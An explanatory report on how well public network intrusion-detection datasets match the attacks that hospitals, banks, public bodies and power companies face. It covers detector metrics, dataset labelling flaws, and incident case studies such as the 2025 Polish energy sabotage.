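# Matching public intrusion datasets to threats in healthcare, finance, energy and government

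## Intrusion detectors and the data they learn from

An intrusion detector is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. Organisations use detectors to catch intruders who get past firewalls and passwords. Researchers have been building them with machine learning for more than two decades, often training and evaluating them on a few public datasets recorded in test networks that imitate an office.

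The networks that need protection often differ from the ones detectors learn from. A hospital network connects scanners and infusion pumps as well as desktop computers, and a power company's network reaches relays and circuit breakers. Engineers call the office computers and servers information technology (IT) and the equipment that controls physical processes operational technology (OT). Anyone judging a detector for a hospital, bank, power company or public body therefore needs to know what data it learned from and how closely that data resembles the site.

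### What a network detector reads

Operators usually install a network detector at a gateway or router, where it can read the traffic of many machines at once. It can work on packets, the small units in which networks carry data, or on flows. A flow is a summary of one network connection. The exporting software gathers all packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol within some stretch of time, and writes a single record with the duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes. (A port is a number that tells a machine which service the traffic is for; 22, for instance, is the usual port for remote login over SSH.)

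Most recent research uses flow records. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, give three reasons: encryption hides the contents of packets, privacy rules restrict who may read them, and busy networks carry too much traffic to inspect in full. Because flow records omit packet contents, they can show that a computer sent 40 megabytes to an outside address in three minutes, but not whether it sent holiday photographs or patient files.

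A detector that classifies each flow separately also loses the order of events. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) gives the example of five connections from one machine to another, on ports 22, 23, 21, 80 and 443. Each could be ordinary on its own, but in sequence they look like a port scan, in which an attacker tries one service after another to find an open one.

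### Signature, supervised and anomaly detectors

A signature detector compares traffic with rules that experts have written for known attacks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) reports that two such detectors, Snort and Suricata, remain common. A signature detector needs no training data and is accurate where it has a rule, but it needs frequent updates and has no rule for an attack that nobody has yet described.

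Supervised detectors learn from labelled examples. The developer gives an algorithm many flows, each labelled "attack" or "harmless" (or with the name of a particular attack), and the algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the attacks from the harmless flows. A common choice is the random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each flow. Supervised detectors need labelled attack data, which is expensive to produce and often contains errors.

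An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Training requires no labelled attacks, so in principle the operator can train it on the site's own traffic. However, if an intruder is active during training, the detector learns to treat the intrusion as normal. After training, any rare but harmless event can set off an alarm. Developers still need labelled attacks to measure how many the detector catches, so they depend on the same public datasets.

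Terminology for detector types varies. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, divides detectors only into signature-based and anomaly-based ones. A supervised classifier fits neither class well, because it learns from known attacks but stores statistical patterns instead of explicit rules. For matching datasets to threats, the important distinction is whether the detector was trained on labelled attacks. If it was, it has learned both the attacks and the normal traffic of someone else's network.

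### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 flows, of which 500 belong to attacks, with the following result.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless flows | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is 450 / 500, or 90%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 450 / 640, or about 70%, so about three in ten alarms waste an analyst's time. The false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that the detector flags, is 190 / 9,500, or 2%.

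Papers often report accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly. Here it is 97.6%, but a program that never raised an alarm would reach 95%. Many also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number (0.79 in this example) and leaves out the 9,310 harmless flows that passed without an alarm. The 44 studies that Parlanti and Catania reviewed usually reported accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but few reported the false positive rate. This omission is a problem for a buyer because precision depends on the attack share, the fraction of all traffic that is malicious, which is 5% here. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be far lower on a real network, where attacks are much rarer.

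### How researchers make a public dataset

Few researchers have access to a working company network, and even fewer have permission to attack one. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Bönninghausen, Uetz and Henze, 2024) gives this as the main reason for the demand for public data, along with the wish to compare methods on the same data.

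Researchers usually build a dataset on a test network of real or virtual machines. Scripts imitate office staff by opening web pages, checking email and moving files. The team then launches attacks at set times with tools that real attackers also use, records every packet, and converts the recording into flows. In Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey, 71% of the datasets contain only imitated normal traffic, and 17% contain only real normal traffic. Real traffic is more faithful, but its owners have to anonymise it, and it may contain undetected attacks.

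Labels come from the attack schedule. If the team flooded a web server from 10:00 to 10:20, every flow between the attacking machine and that server during that time is labeled an attack. This takes little work but leads to predictable errors, because an infected machine also sends routine traffic, clocks drift, and some attack attempts have no effect. Such errors affected CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset for which other researchers later rebuilt the flows and corrected the labels. Campos counts 1,507 flows of password guessing against a web page in the original and 73 in the corrected version, after also dropping unsuccessful attempts from the latter.

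In CICIDS2017, each type of attack ran on particular days and at particular hours. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, got 99.6% accuracy on this dataset with an ordinary random forest. They suspect that several features track the time of recording, a plausible explanation they did not test. Such a feature would be a shortcut, meaning that it separates attack from normal traffic only because of how that particular dataset was recorded.

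### The four general benchmarks

Four general-purpose datasets recur throughout this literature under slightly different names (CICIDS2017 is also called CIC-IDS2017, and CICIDS2018 is also called CSE-CIC-IDS2018).

| Dataset | Year of recording | Setting | Attack types | Records | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | Imitation of a US Air Force base | Denial of service, probing, break-ins from outside, gaining administrator rights | 148,517 | 48% |
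| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Small test network with a commercial traffic generator | Nine classes, among them exploits, denial of service, reconnaissance, backdoors and worms | 2.5 million | 13% |
| CICIDS2017 | 2017 | Small office-style network, five working days | Password guessing, denial of service, web attacks, botnet, infiltration, port scans | 2.8 million | 20% |
| CICIDS2018 | 2018 | Office-style network of 450 machines on Amazon's cloud | Much the same list as in 2017 | 16.2 million | 17% |

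NSL-KDD is a version of KDD Cup 1999 with duplicate records removed. KDD Cup 1999 summarises traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned in 1998, so the traffic behind NSL-KDD is just as old. Goldschmidt and Chudá advise against using any dataset in the DARPA family for benchmarking.

UNSW-NB15 comes from the Cyber Range Lab of UNSW Canberra in Australia. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) praises its modern attack categories and its realistic background traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá criticize its documentation for not describing which weaknesses the attacks exploited or with what settings, so a user cannot tell what a label such as "Exploits" covers.

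The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the other two datasets, the second with Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. The entry *cse cic ids2018* in Fraunhofer FKIE's online dataset catalogue describes the 2018 setting as enterprise IT with synthetic normal activity.

The number of flows for each attack type in these datasets matters as much as the list of attacks. In UNSW-NB15, a single class, "Generic", accounts for two thirds of the attack flows, so a detector that caught every Generic flow and no other attack would have 67% recall. Worms account for 174 of the dataset's 2.5 million flows. CICIDS2017 has 21 flows of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form and can expose a whole customer database. Missing all 21 would lower a detector's overall recall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Because overall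 recall can hide such failures, recall for each attack type is the figure to ask for.

Recent reviews show that research still relies heavily on the four datasets. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 studies from 2019 to 2025, on malware and phishing as well as network traffic. CICIDS2017 appears in 14 of them, UNSW-NB15 in 11, NSL-KDD in 10 and CICIDS2018 in 4, and 58 of the 99 studies used a single dataset. Parlanti and Catania found that the first three of these were also the most used in their 44 studies, although more than 80 datasets exist. Research on newer methods is much the same. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that learn from only a few examples of an attack, counts 11 uses of CICIDS2017 and 6 of CICIDS2018, more than of any other dataset.

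The benchmarks seem to be less dominant at the most selective venues. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023, and found CICIDS2017 in 29% of them and NSL-KDD in just three. Most of the authors had collected their own data. This helps little in choosing a detector, because most of those authors did not publish their data, so outsiders cannot compare it with the network of a hospital or a substation.

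### The MITRE catalogue

Each dataset's makers define labels such as "Exploits" or "Infiltration" themselves, which makes it hard to compare a dataset with the attacks a sector reports. The usual common vocabulary is ATT&CK, a public list of attacker techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observed incidents. It separates tactics, the attacker's goals, from techniques, the ways of reaching them. The matrix for office networks has fourteen tactics, from Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to Impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data). A separate matrix covers industrial control systems.

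Technique T1110, Brute Force, belongs to the tactic Credential Access. The attacker does not know a password and guesses systematically until one works. On the network this appears as a long run of login attempts, often from one address, and a patient attacker can spread them over days. In CICIDS2017, a tool called Patator used this technique to guess passwords for remote login and file transfer, producing 13,832 flows.

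The example also shows the limits of matching by name. T1110 includes cracking stolen password files, which attackers can do on their own machines without sending the victim any packets. A dataset can thus contain one form of a technique and lack the others. Someone also has to decide which technique a label stands for. Chizari and colleagues mapped 312 attack labels and gave each exactly one tactic and one technique to allow comparison, though they knew that real attacks run through several stages. Another team could reasonably map some of those labels differently.

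### Three kinds of mismatch

A dataset can differ from a site in its attacks, its normal traffic, or its protocols and equipment. These mismatches cause different errors and need different fixes.

Finance clearly faces different attacks from those in the general benchmarks. Criminals who target banks rely heavily on emails with malicious attachments and on persuading staff to open them, and *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) found that even the best of the datasets it examined cover these techniques only moderately. The floods and port scans that fill the general benchmarks are a poor substitute. In a flow record, an email with a malicious invoice looks much like any other email. A detector trained on these benchmarks misses such attacks, and its score doesn't reveal the problem because the test data lacks them too.

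Normal traffic can differ even where the attacks are the same. A hospital's scanners, for example, might send image files of several hundred megabytes to an archive all day. A detector that learned from scripted office workers has seen few such transfers outside attacks, and may flag every one as data theft. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that each network has its own users, layout and provider, so an anomaly in one place is routine in another. The benchmarks make these differences harder to spot because they put all harmless traffic into one class. When Wilkinson and Thomson ran a clustering algorithm on that class, it split into three groups in NSL-KDD, four in UNSW-NB15 and six in CICIDS2017. Giving the groups separate labels did not improve their classifiers, so relabelling the old data is unlikely to solve the problem. Campos found that detectors lose much of their performance even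 between CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018, which have the same makers and share most of their attacks.

The gap is widest where the protocols and equipment differ. *UNAD+* (2026) lists the common protocols in CICIDS2017 as those for web traffic, file transfer, remote login and email. A power company's control centre uses others, such as IEC 60870-5-104, which carries measurements from substations and commands to them. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of datasets for the energy sector, includes among its threats Industroyer, malware built to operate substation equipment, and uses both of MITRE's matrices to cover what energy companies face. Bönninghausen and colleagues leave industrial systems out of their survey because they consider them too different from office networks, though other teams have recorded industrial and medical datasets. A detector cannot learn from an office recording what a command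 to open a circuit breaker looks like. Flow records may not help much either, because a malicious command can travel over the same long-lived connection, and in a message of the same size, as the legitimate commands an operator sends every day.

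## Listing the attacks a sector faces

A sector threat profile lists the techniques that attackers use against one kind of organisation, ranks them by frequency and harm, and names the systems and protocols those techniques involve. A buyer needs this profile before looking at datasets, to judge whether a recording contains the attacks the sector faces.

To list the attacks a sector faces, an analyst collects a year or two of reports on the sector and notes how the attackers got in, what they did next, and which machines and services they used. The analyst then translates the notes into techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so that a colleague can compare them with a dataset's labels. The list needs separate columns for frequency and harm because the most frequent attacks may not be the most harmful. Another column should record whether each technique produces traffic that a network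 sensor could detect.

General threat surveys help little in listing the attacks a particular sector faces. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the latest yearly report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and lists floods of traffic, ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment), breaches through suppliers, phishing and misuse of AI. The same list would fit a bank as well as a power company.

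Counts by industry are a better start. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 incidents, most of them from late 2024 to late 2025. Verizon calls an incident a breach only when somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so a flood of traffic that takes a website down is an incident but usually not a breach. The percentages below are shares of breaches.

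| Sector | Incidents | Breaches | Way in: software flaw | Way in: phishing | Way in: misused passwords | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 1,492 | 1,438 | 20% | 14% | 11% | Money 99% |
| Finance and insurance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 22% | 20% | 15% | Money 98% |
| Public administration | 3,634 | 2,410 | 40% | 20% | 8% | Money 69%, espionage 33% |
| Utilities | 638 | 597 | not given | not given | not given | Espionage 71%, money 36% |

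Verizon reports how attackers get into organizations in three sectors, and the methods rank in the same order in each. The sectors differ more in what attackers do once inside and in the equipment they find there.

These figures are only a baseline for any one site. In an appendix to Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue describes an invented hospital that requires a second login factor for email and patient records but not for its VPN, the encrypted connection for remote staff. Phishers have fooled its staff twice in eighteen months, and 28% clicked in a phishing exercise. Such a hospital should rank phishing higher than the sector figure suggests. Martin-Vegue considers a site's own incident history and the results of hired testers the best evidence for such adjustments.

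### Hospitals

The most common attack pattern in healthcare is what Verizon calls system intrusion, a break-in with several steps, and most cases involve ransomware. The intruders log in with stolen passwords or exploit a flaw, encrypt files, and often copy data so they can threaten to publish it. Some skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone.

Staff mistakes, such as letters and emails sent to the wrong person, lost laptops, and databases left open to the internet, come close behind. They have been among the sector's top three patterns in every edition since 2014. They matter to hospitals but don't belong in a profile meant for choosing an intrusion detector. Any percentage of "healthcare breaches" is calculated from a total that includes them.

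Hospital networks differ from others in their use of two protocols, DICOM, which carries scans between imaging machines, archives and doctors' screens, and HL7, which carries admissions, orders and laboratory results between hospital systems. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* describes ransomware groups in healthcare as moving through DICOM and HL7 services and gaining higher privileges on the gateways that connect medical devices. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the paper's references for it are guidance documents from 2020 or earlier, and Verizon's healthcare chapter mentions no attack over either protocol. It is safer to treat DICOM and HL7 as traffic that a detector must recognise as normal, and as a possible attack route that few public reports document.

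The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service shows the usual order of events. On 18 March an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a phishing email. Over the next eight weeks the intruders took over administrator accounts, moved into the networks of several hospitals and copied data out. They set off the ransomware on 14 May, and the health service shut down its IT systems nationwide. A review the service commissioned found that security software had flagged the intruders several times before then, but nobody had opened an investigation.

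The best-known campaign of 2025 took place in late summer, when a criminal group that most reports identify as Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for accounts, purchasing and personnel. According to Verizon, the group compromised more than 100 organisations and then demanded money from them. Education had the most victims, but several healthcare organisations were also affected. A factory might run the same software, so a hospital's profile should include its ordinary office systems as well as its scanners.

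### Banks and insurers

Finance has the same leading pattern as healthcare, involving ransomware, stolen passwords and software flaws. Phishing is more than twice as common as pretexting, in which the attacker deceives an employee with an invented story, often over the phone. Verizon also saw attackers reach financial firms by deceiving their suppliers' staff. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's own cases, puts finance and insurance at 27% of all incidents in 2025, just behind manufacturing, and lists public-facing applications as the main way in.

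*An Evaluation Framework* gives a different list for finance: credential stuffing (trying passwords leaked from other websites), abuse of business logic (using a service's own rules in ways its designers did not intend), and fraud through APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' programs reach the bank. These attacks target customers' accounts more than the bank's internal network. Verizon excludes incidents that affect individuals without a loss to an organisation, so its count probably misses some of this fraud. A bank needs both lists and may need different detectors for them, because much of the fraud arrives as valid, encrypted web requests. Detecting it depends on knowing who is requesting what, which the bank's application can record but a flow record cannot.

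In finance, the protocols to list are web protocols and those that carry payments. Card payments commonly use ISO 8583 messages, and banks send each other payment orders over the SWIFT network.

Verizon's chapter on finance names no victim, and banks publish little about how intruders moved through their systems. The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is one of the few cases where the sequence of the attack is public. The thieves got in through phishing emails the year before and worked their way to the machines connected to SWIFT. They sent 35 payment orders, for nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept its dollars. They also tampered with the SWIFT software so that records of the transfers disappeared. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The orders went out through the central bank's own SWIFT connection,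 as real orders do. The case is now too old to be the only basis for a bank's profile.

### Public bodies

ENISA and Verizon disagree about the main threat to government. ENISA (2025), in a report on EU public administrations, found that ransomware made up 10% of incidents in 2024 and threats to data almost one in five. According to Rowe's *Threat report on public administrations*, which cites the same report, distributed denial of service (flooding websites with traffic) made up 60% of incidents, and political activists carried out nearly 63%, criminals about 16%, and groups linked to states 2.5%. Ministries, parliaments and other central bodies were the targets of 69% of the attacks. In Verizon's breach data, by contrast, groups linked to states appear in 35% of government cases, and organised crime appears most often.

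Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. According to CADE's *ENISA reports rising DDoS attacks against EU public administrations*, the European report is based on 586 publicly reported incidents. Public reports tend to include more activism than espionage, because activists announce their DDoS attacks to get attention and spies hide their intrusions. Verizon's 35% is a share of breaches, almost none of which are DDoS attacks, and covers only the 1,146 of 2,410 breaches where contributors could identify the type of actor. The two sets also cover different countries. A ministry can use both, with DDoS attacks at the top of the frequency column and quiet intrusion at the top of the harm column.

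Of the government breaches in Verizon's data that involved hacking, 82% used a software flaw and 59% used stolen passwords, so at least four in ten used both. Intruders usually target email and the identity system, which holds staff accounts and controls who can log in to what. In February 2025, attackers posed as senior officials and tricked people into approving the attackers' logins to the victims' Microsoft 365 accounts, which bypassed the second login factor. If an intruder then reads the mail from another country, the traffic runs between the intruder and Microsoft's cloud and never crosses the ministry's network.

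The attackers who breached the US Treasury, in an incident made public at the end of 2024, got in through a supplier. According to Verizon, the Chinese state group Silk Typhoon exploited a flaw in cloud-based remote-support software, stole a security key from its maker, BeyondTrust, and used the key to reach Treasury workstations. Verizon's review calls those workstations classified, but the Treasury said at the time that the intruders had obtained unclassified documents. In data from a sensor on the Treasury's network, such a session could look like ordinary help-desk work.

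### Power companies

The gap between how often attacks happen and how much harm they do is widest in the energy sector. Espionage motivated 71% of the utility breaches for which Verizon knows the motive, though its utility category also includes water and gas. Engineers worry about the rare attacks meant to stop equipment, which are better documented publicly than any attacks on banks or hospitals.

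The early cases were in Ukraine, where attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies on 23 December 2015. They had begun months earlier with phishing emails to office staff, and *Mind the Gap* traces their path through the buffer zone between the office and control networks to the substations. On the day, they used the operators' control software to open circuit breakers, then wrecked the converters that link substations to the control centre. In December 2016 the Industroyer malware cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv. It generates grid commands itself, so the attackers no longer needed the operators' control software.

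The newest well-documented case is the sabotage of Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. CERT Polska's August 2026 *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller heat and power plant.

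At the farms, the attackers came in through the device at each site that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. All these gateways were exposed to the internet and accepted a password with no second factor. Operators in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given access to many farms. On 8 December the intruders changed settings on operator computers to make the disks accessible over the network. On Christmas Day they scanned and tried logins at every farm that used one manufacturer's controllers. Four days later they went through the devices at each site in order of network address, logged in with factory-set passwords, and loaded corrupt firmware, deleted system files or changed settings to lock the owners out. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

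The attackers reached the smaller plant through a compromised wind farm. From there they got into a cellular router, and through it into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on that network could contact any other. The attackers began scanning it on 18 December and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network. They explored the plant's systems for a week. On 29 December, between about 5:30 and 10:10 a.m., they switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and set passwords to keep the operators from restarting them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so staff first blamed the contractors' engineers and began repairs while the attackers were still connected. The outage was short,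 and customers did not lose heat.

Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* points out that attackers with this kind of access can stop the process with ordinary commands, without exploiting a software flaw. Netresec makes network-monitoring tools, but its point fits CERT Polska's account. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reproduces advice that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Energy drew from the incident at the farms, which stresses that weak default passwords are not limited to one vendor's products.

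The comparison with Ukraine shows that an energy profile should include administrative services as well as grid protocols, since a list of grid protocols alone would have missed most of the Polish attack. The usual list is Modbus, which reads and sets values in controllers; DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104, which link control centres to substations; and IEC 61850, which works inside the substation and includes messages that can trip a breaker within four milliseconds. Industroyer's operators attacked through such protocols, but the attackers in Poland mostly did not, and at the farms they used administrators' web pages, remote login, file transfer and remote desktop. The link to the grid operator did use DNP3 or its relative IEC 101, over a serial line meant to keep an intruder at a farm from reaching the operator, but the attackers destroyed the equipment at the farm's end of it. The heat plant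 was the only site where an industrial protocol, Siemens's S7, carried the decisive commands.

### What a network sensor can pick up

A technique belongs in a network detector's training data only if it produces traffic that differs from normal traffic. *Mind the Gap* lists 274 techniques used by attackers who target the energy sector and counts 94 of them as visible on a network. That count is too high for this purpose, because it includes any technique whose MITRE entry mentions network data, even if its traffic looks exactly like an administrator's.

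The table below gives the harder judgement for the steps in the four profiles, assuming a sensor that reads flow records and cannot decrypt anything.

| Step | Traffic it produces | Can the sensor tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | One message among thousands | Rarely |
| Login with a stolen or default password | A normal login | Only from an odd address or hour |
| Exploiting a web-facing server | A few web requests | Rarely, though what follows may show |
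| Built-in tools on a captured machine | Often none | No |
| Scanning for machines and services | Many short connections | Yes |
| Remote desktop between machines | A normal session | Only if those two machines rarely connect |
| Copying data out | A large outgoing transfer | Yes, if it is fast or the address is new |
| Encrypting or wiping disks | Little, unless the files sit on a shared drive | Rarely |
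| Flooding a website | An enormous number of requests | Yes |
| Stop command to a controller | One short, valid message | No; this takes a sensor that reads the protocol |

Floods, scans and bulk transfers are clearly visible in network traffic. Floods make up most of ENISA's government incidents, but whoever runs the website will notice one without a machine-learning detector. In attacks on hospitals and banks, the visible steps come after the intruder gets in and before the encryption or theft is complete. In the attack on Ireland's health service, that period lasted eight weeks.

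The large Polish heat plant is a good test of the less visible rows. Suspicious activity there went back to March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind all of it. The early intruders worked mostly during business hours, and the later ones used remote desktop to log in to the same intermediate machine as legitimate staff. CERT Polska's table for office networks lists ten discovery techniques (ways of learning about the victim's systems). Seven of them read information on a machine the attacker already controls, such as its running processes or user folders. The other three probe other machines by scanning for services, listing shared folders and looking for other systems. Software on the computers themselves caught the disk-wiping program and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started.

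A network sensor could have detected much more at the smaller plant. Traffic logs let CERT Polska reconstruct failed logins to the firewall, a scan of the control network on Sunday 21 December, and connections to three Siemens controllers on Christmas Day. Detectors learn to recognize scans well, and this one came eight days before the sabotage. The controller connections are harder to detect because engineers use the same protocol in their normal work. They stood out because of the date and because they came from a communications controller that had no reason to contact the others.

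A sensor's position matters as much as its training. *Mind the Gap* describes the usual layers of sensors. Those at the office boundary watch for malicious mail and malware, those in the control centre's network watch for suspicious file sharing and remote desktop sessions, and those next to the equipment read industrial commands. The attackers at the smaller plant came in through a controller with a modem, so a sensor at the office boundary would have recorded none of their traffic. CERT Polska now advises companies to treat such private mobile networks like the internet and to monitor the connection for unexpected traffic.

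A separate sensor that copies traffic and stores its records elsewhere would also have kept evidence that was otherwise lost, even where it raised no alarm. At the large plant, the attackers added a firewall rule with traffic logging turned off, and at the farms they reset the gateways, which erased the logs.

### How the choice of source shapes the list

An analyst can rank attacks by counting incidents, looking up the techniques of named attacker groups, or asking experts. These methods give different lists, for reasons that have little to do with the sector.

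Breach counts include only successful attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they omit attacks that defenders stopped, which a detector must also recognise. Martin-Vegue warns against reading the counts as probabilities, since ransomware's presence in 48% of Verizon's breaches does not mean that any organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it. Verizon adds that common attacks such as ransomware may be over-represented because samples are so plentiful, while classified breaches are less likely to appear at all, which matters most for government and energy.

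Reporting rules also distort comparisons between sectors. In Verizon's dataset, 96% of healthcare incidents are confirmed breaches, against 34% in finance. Hospitals probably report little besides data leaks, whereas contributors also record denial-of-service floods and failed attempts at banks, so the figures are unlikely to show how often attacks succeed. Verizon says that few contributors supply data on government and that public bodies must report more kinds of incident than private firms.

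Readers also cannot narrow the figures down very far by victim size. Verizon knows the size of the victim in about a third of healthcare incidents, and only 21 of those victims had more than 1,000 employees. For utilities the number is eight. A large hospital group or a national grid company will find almost no organisations like itself in the data.

Lists built from named groups look more precise because MITRE records each group's techniques. *An Evaluation Framework* selects a sector's groups by searching group descriptions for industry keywords, and *Mind the Gap* uses a hand-picked set of groups, malware and campaigns. A keyword search for "hospital" can miss the groups most likely to attack one, because many ransomware crews pick victims for their weak passwords and unpatched devices rather than their industry.

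Investigators can disagree about which group carried out an attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the Polish attack to Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group. CERT Polska based its conclusion on the servers and routers the attackers had used. It also compared the disk-wiping software with tools of another Russian group, Sandworm, but found the resemblance too weak to settle the attribution. A second wiper, used against a manufacturing company on the same day, was probably written largely by a language model and had no distinctive features. Static Tundra had no publicly known record of destructive attacks before this, so a profile based on its past activity would have listed spying but not sabotage.

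Expert judgement is the only one of these sources that can include attacks that have not happened yet or have happened only once, but it reflects the expert's interests and experience. IBM counts its own clients' cases, and a company that makes monitoring tools has an interest in finding threats that call for monitoring. Information-sharing bodies, in which companies in one industry exchange incident reports, hold much of the best sector knowledge, but often share it only with members. ENISA (2026) thanks such bodies from the car industry, aviation and internet domain registries in its latest threat report, but none from health, finance or energy. A hospital, bank or power company that belongs to one should ask it for incident data before relying on public counts.

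Experts can add attack routes that are missing from past records, such as the private mobile network in Poland. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, so it could not have appeared in counts of past attacks or in any group's record. CERT Polska's survey of companies with similar networks found that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland, and it believes that the setup is widespread elsewhere. A grid operator in another country has good reason to include the route in its profile based on this single incident.

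## Checking what public datasets hold for each sector

A hospital or power company with a threat profile can check which of the profile's techniques, machines and protocols appear in a public dataset. For each dataset, the analyst fills in a table with the equipment, the protocols, the number of records for each attack, the length of the recording, and how much of the traffic came from a working site. The last column lists anything in the profile that the dataset lacks. Dataset names are a poor guide to their contents. The "Med" in MedBIoT, for example, refers to the medium size of its test network, not to medicine.

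Goldschmidt and Chudá's index is a good place to start looking for network recordings. They downloaded all 89 datasets, compared them on 13 properties and published their analysis notebooks, so a reader can check a dataset's structure before downloading it. In their view, a lack of data may no longer be the field's main problem, because researchers have never heard of many of the datasets that exist. That may be true of healthcare and energy, where laboratories have released many recordings, but it does not help a bank. The index also stops at 2023 and leaves out datasets that contain only sensor readings, as some industrial ones do.

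### Healthcare

Nearly all the healthcare datasets cover small networked medical devices, which researchers call the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT). The table lists three of these datasets with published counts.

| Dataset | Equipment | Attacks | Records | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WUSTL-EHMS-2020 | Heart and blood-oxygen sensors, a gateway, a server | Reading or altering data on its way to the server | 16,318 | 12.5% |
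| ECU-IoHT | Heart-rate, blood-pressure and temperature sensors, laptops | Floods, port scans, address spoofing | 111,207 | 79% |
| CICIoMT2024 | Consumer wearables, cameras, call buttons, 15 simulated devices | 18 kinds, mostly floods | 8,775,013 | 97% |

*CICIoMT2024* (Dadkhah, Neto and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of the healthcare datasets, recorded on a testbed of 40 devices, 25 real and 15 simulated. Its tables list only 36, so the total seems to include the four small computers that launched the attacks. The seven devices on Wi-Fi are a baby monitor, an emergency pager, a call button and four cameras. Another 14 use Bluetooth and are mostly heart-rate bands and oxygen rings sold for home use. The infusion pump is a program that sends a number between 10 and 100 every four minutes. The testbed has no scanner, bedside monitor or patient-record server.

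The team recorded the devices' normal behaviour for 26 hours over two nights in an empty laboratory, and for another 26 hours while colleagues used them. The attacks include port scans, address spoofing (in which the attacker poses as another machine on the local network to intercept its traffic) and malformed messages over MQTT, a lightweight protocol that sensors use to send readings to a central server. However, floods make up 98% of the attack records, and only 2.6% of all records are harmless.

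The ready-made tables in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoMT dataset 2024* may let a model detect floods by a shortcut. Each row averages a group of packets, 100 for the floods and 10 for everything else, including normal traffic. An average over 100 packets varies less than an average over 10, so a model could learn to recognise the group size instead of the flood. The tables also leave out the Bluetooth devices, whose traffic is supplied only as raw packets, so a study that uses the tables has seven real devices, four of them cameras.

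The dataset makers' random forest reached 99.8% accuracy at telling attacks from normal traffic, but labeling every row an attack would have scored 97.7%. The forest caught almost every attack row and wrongly flagged 1,754 of 37,607 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.7%. When it also had to name the type of attack, it misclassified 219 of 1,744 spoofing rows as normal traffic, a much worse result than for the floods. Scores on this dataset are also hard to compare across papers because not everyone uses the same rows. *FedLC-Trans*, a study of a detector trained across several sites, reports 1.4 million rows.

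Ahmed, Sikos and Haskell-Dowland (2020) collected ECU-IoHT on a test network at Edith Cowan University in Australia between February and June 2020. Of its 111,207 records, 77,920 belong to one attack, the Smurf flood, in which the attacker sends requests in the victim's name so that many machines reply to the victim at once. Routers have blocked the usual form of this attack by default since about 1999. A detector that caught only Smurf floods would have 89% recall. According to *Stacking Ensemble Deep Learning for Real-Time Intrusion Detection in IoMT Environments*, the fields include timestamps and IP addresses. A user should remove both before training, since a model can use either to identify the attacker without detecting any sign of an attack.

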